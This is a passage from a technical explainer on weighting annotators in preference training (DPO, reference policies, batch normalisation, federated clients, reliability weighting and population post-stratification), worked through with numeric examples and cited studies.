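Counting the choices twice has the same effect as starting from a neutral reference policy with a lower beta, $\beta/(1+\beta)$. A beta of 0.5 acts like 0.33, and a beta of 0.1 acts like 0.09. The reference policy contributes a third of the final log-odds when beta is 0.5 but only an eleventh when it is 0.1, so most of the volume weighting comes from the loss when beta is low.

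These results assume that training reaches the exact minimum, both when developers make the reference policy and when they run DPO. A short period of fine-tuning would instead leave much of the base model's behaviour in place. The results also assume that everyone judges the same two responses to one prompt. With more responses, a reference policy fitted to the chosen ones reflects how often each response appeared as well as how much people liked it.

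### Responses the reference policy rarely produces

The formula also means that a style missing from the data behind the reference policy can stay rare even if most annotators prefer it. Suppose the reference policy gives B a probability of only 0.1%, and B has 58% support under equal weighting. DPO would raise B's probability to about 0.2% with a beta of 0.5, or to about 2.5% with a beta of 0.1.

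The reference policy also affects the result when there are more than two responses, because the Borda count determines only the order of the changes that DPO makes to the reference policy's probabilities. In the summary example by Shirali and colleagues, the reference policy produced all three lengths equally often, and the trained model produced medium summaries 36% of the time. If the reference policy had produced medium summaries 10% of the time and the other two lengths 45% each, the trained model would have produced medium ones only 11% of the time.

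Raheja and Pochhi (2026) add, in their survey of preference training, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, that DPO's implicit reward is poorly calibrated where the reference policy's probability is small and undefined where it is zero. Changing the weights in the loss cannot fully make up for a reference policy that was trained on almost no data from some groups.

### One reference policy per annotator

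To make an equally weighted reference policy, Stanford proposes training a separate one, $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{(i)}$, on each reviewer's data and averaging them:

$$\pi_{\text{ref}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\pi_{\text{ref}}^{(i)}$$

Training a separate reference policy for each reviewer would be hard to do well. With three reviews per paper, the conference in the example would collect an average of six reviews per reviewer, far too few to teach a language model someone's taste, and the developers would have to train 5,000 models. Because the reference policies stay fixed, the developers would need to compute each one's probabilities for the responses in the dataset only once, but they would still have to run every model on every response.

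Fine-tuning a single model can give the same result. Let $N_i$ now be the number of examples from person $i$, and weight each example by $1/N_i$. Fine-tuning minimises

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{1}{N_i}\sum_{k=1}^{N_i}\log\pi(y_{ik}\mid x_{ik})$$

If everyone responds to the same prompts in the same proportions, the minimum is

$$\pi(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i q_i(y\mid x)$$

where $q_i(y \mid x)$ is the share of person $i$'s examples for prompt $x$ that have the response $y$. This is the average of the individual reference policies, provided that each of them fits its own data exactly. One training run replaces 5,000.

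The two methods differ when people respond to different prompts. Let $c_i(x)$ be the share of person $i$'s examples that concern prompt $x$. The single model then learns

$$\pi(y\mid x) = \frac{\sum_i c_i(x)\,q_i(y\mid x)}{\sum_i c_i(x)}$$

People who devoted more of their examples to a prompt have more influence on the answer to it. Suppose the busy annotator supplied 72 examples about recipes and 8 about legal advice, and the other four supplied all 5 of theirs about legal advice. For simplicity, treat each subject as one prompt. The busy annotator's influence would then be as follows:

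| Method | Influence on legal advice | Influence on recipes |
|---|---|---|
| One model, each example counts the same | 29% | 100% |
| One model, weights of $1/N_i$ | 2% | 100% |
| Average of five separate models | 20% | 20% |
| One model, weights of 1 divided by the person's examples on that subject | 20% | 100% |

Weights of $1/N_i$ give the busy annotator only 2% of the influence on legal advice because most of that person's weight goes to recipes. Averaging five models gives everyone a fifth of the influence on both subjects. But four of the models have seen no examples about recipes, so their answers about recipes would come mainly from whatever the model did before fine-tuning. These answers would make up 80% of the average and outweigh the only person who supplied any examples about recipes.

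The weighting in the last row gives equal influence to everyone who supplied examples on a subject. This seems closest to the textbook's goal, but developers would have to decide which prompts count as the same subject. Reviewers at a conference mostly read different papers, so if every paper counted as a separate subject, almost everyone would have a weight of 1 and the result would be close to volume weighting.

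### Ways of averaging reference policies

Stanford's formula takes the arithmetic mean of the probabilities across people. Researchers who combine several language models as references have used other averages. They start from the penalty in RLHF, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy and the reference policy. This is the average, over the policy's responses, of the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference policy's.

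With several reference policies $\pi_i$, a natural choice is to add up the penalties with weights $\alpha_i$ that sum to 1. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) proves that this is equivalent to using a single reference policy, their geometric mean:

$$\bar\pi(y\mid x) \propto \prod_i \pi_i(y\mid x)^{\alpha_i}$$

This is because the penalty contains the logarithm of each reference policy's probability. A weighted sum of these logarithms is the logarithm of a weighted geometric mean, and the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1 does not affect which policy is best.

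Measuring the divergence in the opposite direction, by averaging over the reference policies' responses instead of those of the policy being trained, gives the arithmetic mean. Ordinary fine-tuning measures it this way, which is why weighted fine-tuning produced an arithmetic mean above. But reversing the penalty also changes the formula for the best policy, so developers could no longer use the DPO loss unchanged.

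An earlier paper by Le, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Reference Preference Optimization for Large Language Models*, used an approximation to the summed penalties that produces a weighted harmonic mean:

$$\tilde\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x) = \left(\sum_k \frac{\alpha_k}{\pi_k(y\mid x)}\right)^{-1}$$

The table compares the three averages in two cases with five equally weighted people. The first is the running example, in which the individual reference policies assign probabilities of 0.9, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3 to A. In the second, four of the policies assign A a probability of 0.5 and the fifth assigns it 0.0001. The geometric and harmonic means are rescaled so that the probabilities of A and B add up to 1.

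| Average | Reference policy's chance of A, running example | Trained policy's chance of A, equal loss, beta 0.5 | Reference policy's chance of A with one strong dissenter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 42% | 28% | 40% |
| Geometric | 44% | 29% | 14% |
| Harmonic | 52% | 36% | 0.1% |

In the running example, the arithmetic and geometric means are close. The harmonic mean turns a majority for B into a slight majority for A, even though everyone has the same weight. With a strong dissenter, the geometric mean falls to 14% and the harmonic mean almost to zero. So equal weights give people equal influence only under the arithmetic mean. The other two give more influence to people who consider a response very unlikely, in effect a partial veto.

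The arithmetic mean has its own weakness, which is that one person's model can dominate it when responses are long. A response's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the words and word fragments that a model produces one at a time. If one person's model gives each token a slightly higher probability than the others do, the difference can grow to a factor of millions over a few hundred tokens. The average is then almost exactly that model's probability divided by the number of people, so any response that at least one person would plausibly write is also plausible under the average.

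Developers could also use Multi-DPO, which computes a DPO loss for each reference policy and adds up the losses with weights $\alpha_k$. In the running example, with equal weights and a beta of 0.5, this would give A a 27% chance, close to the results for the arithmetic and geometric means. Le and colleagues argue that Multi-DPO corrects wrong rankings more slowly than their method when the reference policies agree on the direction of the error.

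Their experiments support their method for combining language models. On the hardest of three small preference datasets, in one pairing of a Llama and a Mistral model, it predicted choices correctly 61.3% of the time, compared with 54.8% for DPO with one reference policy and 45.6% for Multi-DPO, averaged over five runs. On general benchmarks, the average gain over DPO was 1.2%. The reference policies were different language models, so the results give no evidence on whether combining references trained on different annotators would work.

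The method's option to set $\alpha_k$ automatically would be unsuitable for weighting people equally, because it gives more weight to a reference policy that separates the two responses more sharply. In the running example, the busy annotator would get 39% of the weight instead of 20%. A model trained on very few examples can also be overconfident, so a sharp separation may not mean that the person felt strongly. *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) also treats the weights on reference models as something to choose carefully, but for annotators the choice depends on whom the model should represent as well as on performance.

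### The influence of the reference policy in practice

A low beta makes the reference policy nearly irrelevant under the two-response formula. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, tested a range of beta values on two models with about 7 billion parameters. They trained on 64,000 pairs of responses scored by GPT-4, so human annotators had no direct influence through the loss. They evaluated the models on AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with GPT-4's own.

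For each validation pair, they also checked whether the trained policy gave the preferred response the higher probability, and whether training had raised its probability more, relative to the reference policy, than that of the rejected response. The results for the Mistral model were:

| Beta | AlpacaEval 2 score | Preferred response gained more | Preferred response had the higher probability |
|---|---|---|---|
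| Before DPO | 7.57 | – | 43.5% |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 71.8% | 49.5% |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 74.6% | 54.4% |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 75.1% | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | 76.6% | 70.4% |

The best score came at a beta of 0.01, a tenth of the value that two well-known earlier projects used. At that value, the formula predicts that equal weights in the loss would easily overcome a volume-weighted reference policy in the running example. But the last two columns show that real training fell well short of reversing the reference policy's rankings. It usually moved probability in the right direction, but often not far enough to put the preferred response ahead.

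Chen and colleagues found the same pattern with human comparisons. They trained models of three sizes, up to 7 billion parameters, on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. In the run they describe in most detail, the model with the lowest loss on held-out data correctly ranked fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference policy had ranked wrongly. They also calculated that Zephyr, a published DPO model, would typically rank 99% of pairs in another dataset correctly if it were perfectly trained, but it ranked 42% correctly.

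Differences in log-probability under the reference policy can grow with response length. Suppose the reference policy gives each token of A a log-probability 0.1 higher than each token of B, and each response has 200 tokens. The total difference is then 20, compared with 1.27 in the running example. If 58% of the weighted choices favour B, the loss shifts this difference towards B by only 0.32/β, so β would have to be below 0.016 for B to overtake A. Most of such a difference would come from wording and length and have little to do with annotators' tastes.

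These ranking results probably exaggerate how much the reference policy affects behaviour. They concern the exact texts in a dataset, whereas users notice kinds of answer, such as long or short ones. The Mistral model's score more than doubled even though it still ranked about 40% of pairs wrongly. But the results do make it unsafe to assume that a low beta is enough for equal weights in the loss to cancel a skewed reference policy.

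The choice of reference policy can also change the best value of beta. When Liu and colleagues used a stronger Mistral model as the reference, the trained model's best score rose from 16.25 to 20.25, at a beta of 1. Tulu 2 also did best at a beta of 1 with a stronger reference from the Llama family, but its score rose only from 10.46 to 11.17. With a less compatible reference, Tulu 2 scored below its starting point. In the running example, a volume-weighted reference policy and an equally weighted loss would give A a 72% chance at a beta of 1. Developers who use a strong reference policy with a beta this high therefore have more reason to find out whose data trained it.

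None of these experiments varies how much each annotator counts in the data behind the reference policy. Liu et al. and Le et al. change which language model serves as the reference, and Chen et al. change how much influence it has. A direct test would need a dataset with annotator identifiers and four training runs, one for each row of the table of volume and equal weights above. If the formula holds, changing the annotator weights behind the reference policy should shift the log-odds by the same amount whichever weights the loss uses.

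### Losses without a reference policy

Some newer methods remove the reference policy from the loss. SimPO (Simple Preference Optimization) scores each response by the policy's own log-probability divided by the response's length, and requires the chosen response to score higher than the rejected one by a set margin. ORPO (Odds Ratio Preference Optimization) combines fine-tuning on the chosen responses with a term that raises their odds relative to those of the rejected ones. Raheja and Pochhi classify both as needing no reference model.

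In the two-response case, removing the reference policy from DPO removes $L_{\text{ref}}$ from the formula, which has the same effect as a reference policy that gives A and B equal probability. With equal weights and a beta of 0.5, A's chance would be 34%, compared with 65% under a volume-weighted reference policy. Without the reference policy, weighting each comparison by $1/N_i$ would correct the whole loss. The same is true of ORPO, because both of its terms use the same comparisons.

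SimPO's margin widens the gap between two responses' length-adjusted scores without changing which response wins. It has no effect when A and B have equal support. With 42% support for A, a margin of 1 widens the difference from −0.32 to −0.59. The margin would amplify an error in the weighting in the same way.

The evidence on quality is mixed. Raheja and Pochhi describe SimPO as outperforming DPO in their survey. Liu and colleagues tested a simpler loss that removes the reference policy, and its best score was 12.84, against 16.25 for DPO. Its answers were also about twice as long. ORPO scored 14.7 under comparable conditions. ORPO had appeared better than DPO in an earlier comparison, but that comparison used a DPO model with a beta of 0.1, which Liu and colleagues found too high.

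Developers can also reduce the reference policy's influence without removing it. Chen and colleagues multiplied its log-odds by a factor between 0 and 2. In the running example, with a beta of 0.5 and equal weights in the loss, any factor below about 0.51 would let B win despite a volume-weighted reference policy. But when Chen and colleagues' models moved far from the reference policy, they ranked more pairs correctly but won fewer comparisons of newly generated answers. The researchers suspect that moving too far damages abilities the model acquired in pretraining.

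A model trained without a reference policy still has a starting point. If developers begin with a model fine-tuned on an archive of reviews written mostly by seniors, those reviews shape its behaviour before it trains on any comparisons. The formula leaves out the starting point because it describes the result of perfect training. Real training stops well short of that, so some of the seniors' extra influence would probably remain.

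## Giving each annotator equal weight

Developers who want every annotator to count equally in the preference loss can reweight the comparisons, change how often training uses them, or limit how many they keep from each person. These methods are meant to produce the same average, but they have different drawbacks, and small details of the training code can undo their effect.

### Weights, draws and caps

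The most direct method averages twice, first over each person's comparisons and then over people:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{equal}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{N_i}\sum_{k=1}^{N_i}\ell_{ik}$$

Here $\ell_{ik}$ is the preference loss on annotator $i$'s $k$-th comparison. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) uses the factor $1/N_i$ this way in a method for choosing representative panels. A developer counts each person's comparisons and multiplies the loss on each one by $\bar N/N_i$, where $\bar N$ is the mean number of comparisons per person. The average weight is then 1, so the usual learning rate still applies. In the running example, the mean is 20, so each of the busy annotator's comparisons has a weight of 0.25 and each of the others' has a weight of 4.

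$N_i$ must be counted after any filtering, and it depends on how developers turn ratings into comparisons. PRISM participants scored responses, and Sana and colleagues made a comparison from every pair of responses in the same turn with different scores. A turn with four differently scored responses produces six comparisons and a turn with two produces one, so people who held the same number of conversations can have different values of $N_i$. The factor $1/N_i$ corrects for this difference between people, but within one person's data, the turn with four responses still counts six times as much as the turn with two.

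Developers can also leave the loss unchanged and draw an annotator at random, then one of that person's comparisons. As Sana and colleagues point out, this has the same average loss as weighting. It produces steadier updates, because no single comparison has a weight of 4. At the start of training in the running example, updates from weighted comparisons vary about three times as much as those from comparisons drawn by person. But in 100 draws by person, training would use each comparison from the other four annotators about four times and leave at least 60 or so of the busy annotator's 80 unused.

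A cap limits how many comparisons each annotator can contribute. It gives annotators exactly equal weight only if it is no higher than the number of comparisons from the least active annotator. Otherwise, the result lies between the average weighted by volume and the average weighted by person.

| Cap per person | Comparisons kept | Busy annotator's share of them | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 80% | 0.78 |
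| 40 | 60 | 67% | 0.70 |
| 20 | 40 | 50% | 0.60 |
| 5 | 25 | 20% | 0.42 |

A cap of five discards three quarters of the data but reduces precision only slightly here. The standard deviation of A's share is 8.6 percentage points with the cap and 8.2 when all 100 comparisons are kept and weighted. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the four people who supplied five comparisons each, and more data from the busy annotator cannot reduce it.

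Developers who cap each person's comparisons after collection should keep a random selection. Keeping the earliest ones would favour beginners' habits, since Bai and colleagues suspected that experienced workers' conversations had become more esoteric. Capping during collection lets developers spend the savings on more people, but it works only if each account belongs to a different person, which fake accounts can prevent.

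### Normalising within a batch

Training computes the loss on a small batch of comparisons at each step. Sana and colleagues divide the weighted sum of the losses in a batch $\mathcal{B}$ by the sum of its weights:

$$\widehat{\mathcal{L}}_{\text{batch}} = \frac{\sum_{b\in\mathcal{B}}\omega_b\,\ell_b}{\sum_{b\in\mathcal{B}}\omega_b}$$

For equal weighting, $\omega_b$ is $1/N_i$, where $i$ is the person who made comparison $b$. Dividing by the sum of the weights means that multiplying every weight by the same number has no effect. Sana and colleagues found that this division also kept the size of the updates stable.

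In a small batch, however, the division partly restores volume weighting. With one comparison per batch, the weight appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels, so every comparison counts the same. With four per batch, 41% of batches in the running example contain only the busy annotator's comparisons. Their low weights also cancel, so each of these batches moves the model as much as any other. The table gives the share for A that training would target if batches were drawn at random from a large dataset with the same proportions.

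| Comparisons per batch | A's share |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.59 |
| 8 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.45 |
| 32 | 0.43 |
| Whole dataset | 0.42 |

With fewer than eight comparisons per batch, the model would prefer A even though the developer had set equal weights. The distortion grows with the spread of the weights, so a dataset with a few extremely active people needs larger batches.

When training runs on several processors, Sana and colleagues add up the weights across all of them before dividing by the total. Otherwise, the distortion would depend on the number of comparisons on each processor, which can be very small for large models. The same problem arises when a developer splits a batch into pieces to save memory and normalises each piece separately. Dividing by a fixed number instead of the batch's own sum removes the distortion at any batch size, but makes the updates more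 variable. Drawing annotators at random avoids the distortion because every comparison in a batch then has the same weight.

### Client weights in federated training

In federated training, comparisons stay on the devices or in the institutions that collected them. Each participant, called a client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the new parameters to a server, which averages them. Jiang (2026), in *Distributed Direct Preference Optimization*, writes that the server typically weights each client by its number of comparisons, which is volume weighting if each client is one person. Jiang also analyses a decentralised version, in which clients average their parameters with their neighbours' without a server. Its objective gives every client the same weight.

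Jiang calls the two objectives slightly different and studies how quickly training converges under each. With the five annotators as clients, the difference is between 0.78 and 0.42. A developer who chose the decentralised version for privacy would therefore also change how much each annotator's preferences count.

The server often uses only some of the clients in each round and divides by their total data. This distorts the result in the opposite direction from small batches. If the server picks two of the five clients at random, the busy annotator takes part in 40% of rounds and has 94% of the weight in those rounds, which is 38% of the weight overall. With small updates, the training target is then a share of 0.53 for A. With one client per round, the data sizes cancel, and the nominally volume-weighted system weights everyone equally.

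Weighting clients equally gives people equal weight only if each client is one person. Jiang's examples of clients include hospitals as well as phone users. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025), the clients were countries. The researchers trained a small model, Gemma-2B-it, on 2,554 questions from Pew's international surveys. In each round, a separate predictor for each country scored the model's answers, and the server combined the scores into one reward.

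The evaluation compared the plain average, the lowest score, the highest score and an adaptive rule that gives more weight to countries the model has served badly. Under the adaptive rule, a country would get 2.7 times the weight of another whose past score was 0.1 higher. When the scores are similar, with a standard deviation of up to about a third of their mean, the rule switches to the plain average. Srewa and colleagues report that the adaptive rule was consistently the fairest and that its alignment scores remained competitive. Their fairness index measures only how similar the countries' scores are, so a model that served every country equally badly would get a perfect score. They did not test weighting by data size, so a developer cannot use their results to judge what is lost or gained by moving from volume to equal weights.

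### The cost in precision

The formula for the effective number of annotators, applied to the weights of the comparisons, measures how much precision equal weighting costs:

$$\frac{\left(\sum_b \omega_b\right)^2}{\sum_b \omega_b^2} = \frac{5^2}{80\times(1/80)^2 + 20\times(1/5)^2} = \frac{25}{0.8125} \approx 31$$

If all choices were equally variable, the 100 comparisons would carry about as much information after weighting as 31 equally weighted ones. The busy annotator's choices are more predictable than the others', so the actual loss of information is greater. For these five people, the variance of A's estimated share is 0.0011 under volume weighting and 0.0068 when each person has equal weight, about six times as large.

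That is small compared with the error that volume weighting can introduce. If the five annotators are the target population, volume weighting is off by 0.36, a squared error of 0.13, which is about 19 times the variance of the equal-weighted estimate. Volume weighting would have the lower expected squared error only if the two averages differed by less than 7.5 percentage points. Collecting ten times as many comparisons from each annotator would cut both variances to a tenth but leave the gap between the averages unchanged.

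The order of the variances can also reverse. Suppose the five people are a random sample from a wider population and volume is unrelated to preference, so that both rules estimate the same average. The result now varies for another reason, which is that a different sample would have contained people with different tastes. Let $\tau^2$ be the variance of preference rates between people, $a_i$ annotator $i$'s share of the total weight, and $p_i$ that person's rate of choosing A. Then

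$$\operatorname{Var} = \sum_i a_i^2\left(\tau^2 + \frac{p_i(1-p_i)}{N_i}\right)$$

We estimate from the five rates that $\tau^2$ is 0.072, dividing by four instead of five because we are now estimating the spread in the wider population. Volume weighting gives the busy annotator 80% of the weight, so the result depends mainly on which person happened to be busy.

| Rule | Variance if the five are the whole target | Variance if the five are a sample |
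|---|---|---|
| Volume weighting | 0.0011 | 0.048 |
| Equal weighting | 0.0068 | 0.021 |

In the running example, volume weighting has lower variance than equal weighting only in the first column, so Stanford's rating of it as the lower-variance method holds only there. With these volumes, equal weighting has the lower variance whenever the standard deviation of people's preference rates exceeds about 11 percentage points.

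The second column also matters for how a developer should spend money. Collecting ten times as many comparisons from the same five people would reduce the equal-weighted variance only from 0.021 to 0.015, because there would still be only five people. Keeping the total at 100 comparisons but collecting five from each of 20 similar people would reduce it to about 0.005. The best number of comparisons per person depends on the cost of recruiting and training people.

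### A compromise between the rules

If volume is unrelated to preference, neither rule has the lowest possible variance. The best weights are inversely proportional to each person's total variance, the term in brackets in the formula above:

$$a_i \propto \frac{1}{\tau^2 + p_i(1-p_i)/N_i}$$

For the busy annotator, the sampling variance is 0.9 × 0.1 / 80, or about 0.001, and the total variance is 0.073. For each of the others, the sampling variance is 0.3 × 0.7 / 5 = 0.042, and the total is 0.114. The busy annotator therefore gets 28% of the weight and each of the others gets 18%, which makes A's share 0.47.

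If everyone had the same preferences, $\tau^2$ would be zero and the formula would give volume weighting. If everyone supplied many comparisons, the sampling variances would be close to zero and the formula would give nearly equal weighting. Someone who made only one comparison would get about a quarter of the busy annotator's weight, which keeps such people from dominating the result.

Here the compromise lowers the variance only from 0.0212 to 0.0205. If busy people have different tastes, it is also biased towards those tastes, and five annotators are too few to tell whether they do. The formula can also give too much weight to people who have made few choices. Someone who happened to choose A five times out of five would appear to have no sampling variance, so developers should estimate the sampling variance from everyone's choices together.

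### Networks that fit every choice

Loss weights matter most where comparisons conflict. If each pair has only one or a few choices, a large enough network might fit every choice, and the weights may then hardly matter.

A simple calculation shows why. Suppose each pair has its own reward difference $d$, one recorded choice and a weight $w$. The weighted loss is $-w\log\sigma(d)$, which keeps falling as $d$ grows, whatever the weight. If training starts with $d$ at zero and moves it by many small steps, then $d$ satisfies

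$$e^{d} + d = 1 + wt$$

where $t$ is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. The table gives the model's predicted chance of the recorded choice for the two weights in the running example.

| Amount of training ($t$) | Comparison by the busy annotator (weight 0.25) | Comparison by another annotator (weight 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 79% |
| 10 | 72% | 97% |
| 1,000 | 99.6% | 99.97% |

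The weights make a large difference early in training. By the end, the model has learned both choices almost perfectly, and the weights have mainly changed the order in which it learned them. Its answer to a new prompt would then depend on which training examples the prompt resembled, and most of those examples would still come from the busy annotator. Drawing comparisons by person has the same weakness, because it only repeats some comparisons more often. A cap avoids this by removing the surplus comparisons from the dataset.

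Preference training usually stops long before this point. The DPO models that Chen and colleagues examined still ranked many of their pairs wrongly. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* also gives direct evidence that weights can change a reward model. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) trained a model with half a billion parameters on 155,577 votes from Arena, and adjusted each vote's weight by calculating how a small change in it would affect the finished model's errors on a separate set of science, mathematics and coding comparisons.

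On new comparisons of the same kind, the learned weights reduced the loss by 15% relative to unweighted training, to 0.578. The best method that kept or discarded whole votes reached 0.619. The unweighted loss must have been about 0.68, barely below the 0.69 of a model that always predicts 50%, which left plenty of room for improvement. Driss and colleagues stopped training early, when results on 100 held-out examples were best, which is when weights should have the most effect. They chose the weights to improve performance on a subject and did not test weights of $1/N_i$. A developer could test those with little compute by training two small reward models, one with these weights and one without, and comparing how well each predicts the choices of people who supplied little data.

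### Careless annotators and missing identifiers

Equal weighting gives someone who clicked five times at random as much influence as someone who judged 80 pairs with care. If people who contribute little are also careless, equal weighting adds noise and pulls every preference share towards 50%.

PRISM offers some evidence for this concern. Ghafouri and colleagues examined pairs of very similar exchanges scored by the same person, and counted a pair as inconsistent if its scores were at least 15 points apart. Across all pairs, 20% were inconsistent, but the median annotator was inconsistent on 56% of their own pairs. The average rate over annotators must therefore be at least 28%. Because this is higher than the 20% across all pairs, annotators with more pairs must have been more consistent. However, the number of pairs depends on how often someone repeated a prompt, which is different from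 how much they contributed. In PluriHarms, where people rated the harmfulness of prompts and nearly everyone rated the same pairs, the rate was 36% across all pairs and 37% for the median annotator.

Busy annotators can be careless as well, especially when they are paid per task. A developer therefore needs some measure of care other than volume. Paid annotators can answer test questions with known answers, but a company cannot easily do this with users who write their own prompts. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose showing users one response from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. Attentive users should choose the stronger model more often, while people who click at random choose it half the time. The chance that user $j$ picks the stronger model is

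$$\frac{1}{2} + \eta_j\left(\mu - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

where $\mu$ is the rate for a fully attentive user and $\eta_j$ is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. An algorithm estimates attentiveness from each user's record, and the developer keeps only the data from attentive users.

The main version of the method assumes that $\mu$ is the same for everyone, so someone who sincerely prefers the weaker model's style half the time would look like a random clicker. Cai and Li acknowledge that, without outside information, a fully attentive user with a $\mu$ of 0.6 looks the same as one with an attentiveness of 0.2 and a $\mu$ of 1.

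The test is also weak for annotators with few comparisons, whose influence equal weighting increases the most. Suppose $\mu$ is 0.7 and a developer keeps users who chose the stronger model in at least 60% of their comparisons. Among users with five comparisons each, this would discard 16% of fully attentive users and keep half of those who click at random. Among users with 80 comparisons each, it would discard about 2% and keep about 5%. The developer can therefore judge quite well whether the busy annotator is careful, but learns little about the other four.

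None of these corrections can be made after the data is collected if the dataset doesn't record who made each choice. Two datasets that *RE-PO* used, both based on the UltraFeedback collection of prompts, have no annotator identifiers. Developers who want to publish data without identifying anyone could attach $N_i$ to each comparison, which is enough for equal weighting. But the counts would be wrong for anyone who used only part of the dataset, and an unusual count could identify a person.

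### Weighting annotators by reliability

*RE-PO*, a method for weighting annotators by reliability, assumes that every pair has one true preference and that each recorded choice either matches it or is an error. It estimates a reliability $\eta$ for each annotator, the chance that one of their choices is correct. If the model being trained gives a probability $p$ that the chosen response is truly the better one, the probability that the record is correct is

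$$w = \frac{p\,\eta}{p\,\eta + (1-p)(1-\eta)}$$

The algorithm alternates between calculating $w$ for each comparison and updating the model and the annotators' reliabilities. The model update counts each comparison with weight $w$ as recorded and with weight $1-w$ as if the annotator had chosen the other response. The reliability update moves each annotator's reliability towards the average $w$ of their comparisons. If an annotator's reliability is 0.9 and the model gives their choice a 50% chance, $w$ is 0.9. If the model gives it only a 5% chance, $w$ falls to 0.32, and the comparison counts mostly as a vote for the response the annotator rejected.

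On MultiPref, which has 227 annotators, this raised the AlpacaEval 2 score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 36.7% with ordinary DPO to 41.1%. The score of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model rose from 28.8% to 31.8%. These scores are length-adjusted win rates judged by another language model, so they don't measure how well the trained model reflects the 227 annotators. Most annotators received high reliabilities, but the choices of a sizeable minority counted for less.

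The gain may not come mainly from telling annotators apart. The method's largest improvement for the Mistral model, 7.0 points, came on data without annotator identifiers, where the researchers treated all the choices as one person's. That gain shrank to between 2.4 and 2.9 points when they set the initial reliability to values other than 0.9.

The method assumes one true preference, which makes it risky when people have different tastes. In the running example, suppose the model can fit the pair freely, starts with a 50% chance for A, and gives everyone a starting reliability of 0.9. Because the busy annotator supplied most of the comparisons, the model's estimate soon moves towards A, and its reliability estimates for the other four fall. Repeating the two steps until the estimates settle gives A a 91% chance, compared with 78% under ordinary volume weighting. The busy annotator ends with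 a reliability of 0.98 and the others with 0.26 each, so their votes for B now count as evidence for A.

If the developer first weights each comparison by $1/N_i$, the same procedure has the opposite result. The model leans towards B, the chance of A eventually falls to about 10%, and the busy annotator is the one rated unreliable. The initial weighting determines whose taste the method treats as error. Real annotators judge many pairs, mostly less divisive than this one, so someone with unusual taste on a few questions would still be rated fairly reliable. The risk of being treated as unreliable is greatest for people who differ from the majority on most of what they rate.

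*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) weights each comparison separately and does not use annotator identifiers. Training begins with ordinary DPO. The method then keeps full weight on comparisons that the model agrees with or contradicts only mildly. It reduces the weight of comparisons that the model contradicts more strongly, and can reverse them completely.

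The process starts from a volume-weighted model, so it flags some people's choices as doubtful far more often than others'. After DPO on the running example, the model favours A, so the 22 comparisons in which annotators chose B could be flagged. These make up 10% of the busy annotator's data and 70% of everyone else's.

Luo and colleagues also prove a limit on how reliably a single choice can be classified as correct or mistaken. Even if the true reward difference $d$ is known, and errors and correct choices are equally likely beforehand, the chance of misclassifying a choice is at least $1/(1+e^{|d|})$. For a difference of 1, which corresponds to a 73% preference, this minimum is 27%. Their method performed well when 10–30% of the training labels were reversed. Its win rate did not fall as the share of reversed labels rose, and it beat DPO trained on clean labels, so the gain cannot come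 only from undoing the reversals. The reversed labels in that experiment were errors by construction, unlike choices made by people with different tastes.

### Filtering inconsistent annotators

Removing inconsistent annotators can shift the result in one direction, although consistency seems a safer test than agreement with the majority because it compares people with themselves. In PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on a 0–100 scale than the less consistent half. Removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

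Their abstract describes the 13-point figure as the effect of filtering, but in the analysis it is the difference between the two groups. If the groups are equal in size, removing the inconsistent half would raise the overall mean by about half that difference, or 6.6 points.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that combining ratings without accounting for consistency gives unstable judgments too much influence. Their data could also be explained by how people use the rating scale. Someone who rates nearly every prompt close to 100 has less room to be inconsistent than someone who uses the middle of the scale. If so, a filter based on the size of these inconsistencies would remove people with moderate views, even if they had judged carefully. The researchers found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the inconsistency, so the filter would probably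 not exclude any of the groups they measured. They leave open whether it would improve a reward model.

Before discarding or down-weighting anyone, a developer can check whether the suspect annotators agree with one another. Annotators who share a minority taste lean the same way instead of splitting evenly, as random clickers would. In the running example, the four less active annotators chose B in about 14 of their 20 comparisons. Random clicking would produce at least 14 votes for B about 6% of the time, so confirming even this fairly clear pattern would require more data.

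## Weighting groups to match a population

Giving every annotator equal weight makes the result represent the annotators, who may not resemble the target population. Suppose 70 of 100 annotators belong to one group and 30 to another, but each group makes up half of the population. The first group prefers A 60% of the time and the second prefers it 30% of the time. With equal weighting, A's share is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.51, so the model would lean slightly towards A. In the population, A's share is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.45. The factor $1/N_i$ can't correct this error, which comes from who took part, because it only adjusts for how much each person did.

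### Stratified sampling and post-stratification

Developers can correct the mix of people before or after they collect the data. In stratified sampling, they divide the population into groups and decide in advance how many people to recruit from each, which here would be 50. In post-stratification, they keep the 100 annotators they have and multiply each person's weight by their group's share of the population divided by its share of the annotators. This gives a weight of 0.5/0.7 = 0.71 to each member of the first group and 0.5/0.3 = 1.67 to each member of the second. Either method brings A's share to 0.45.

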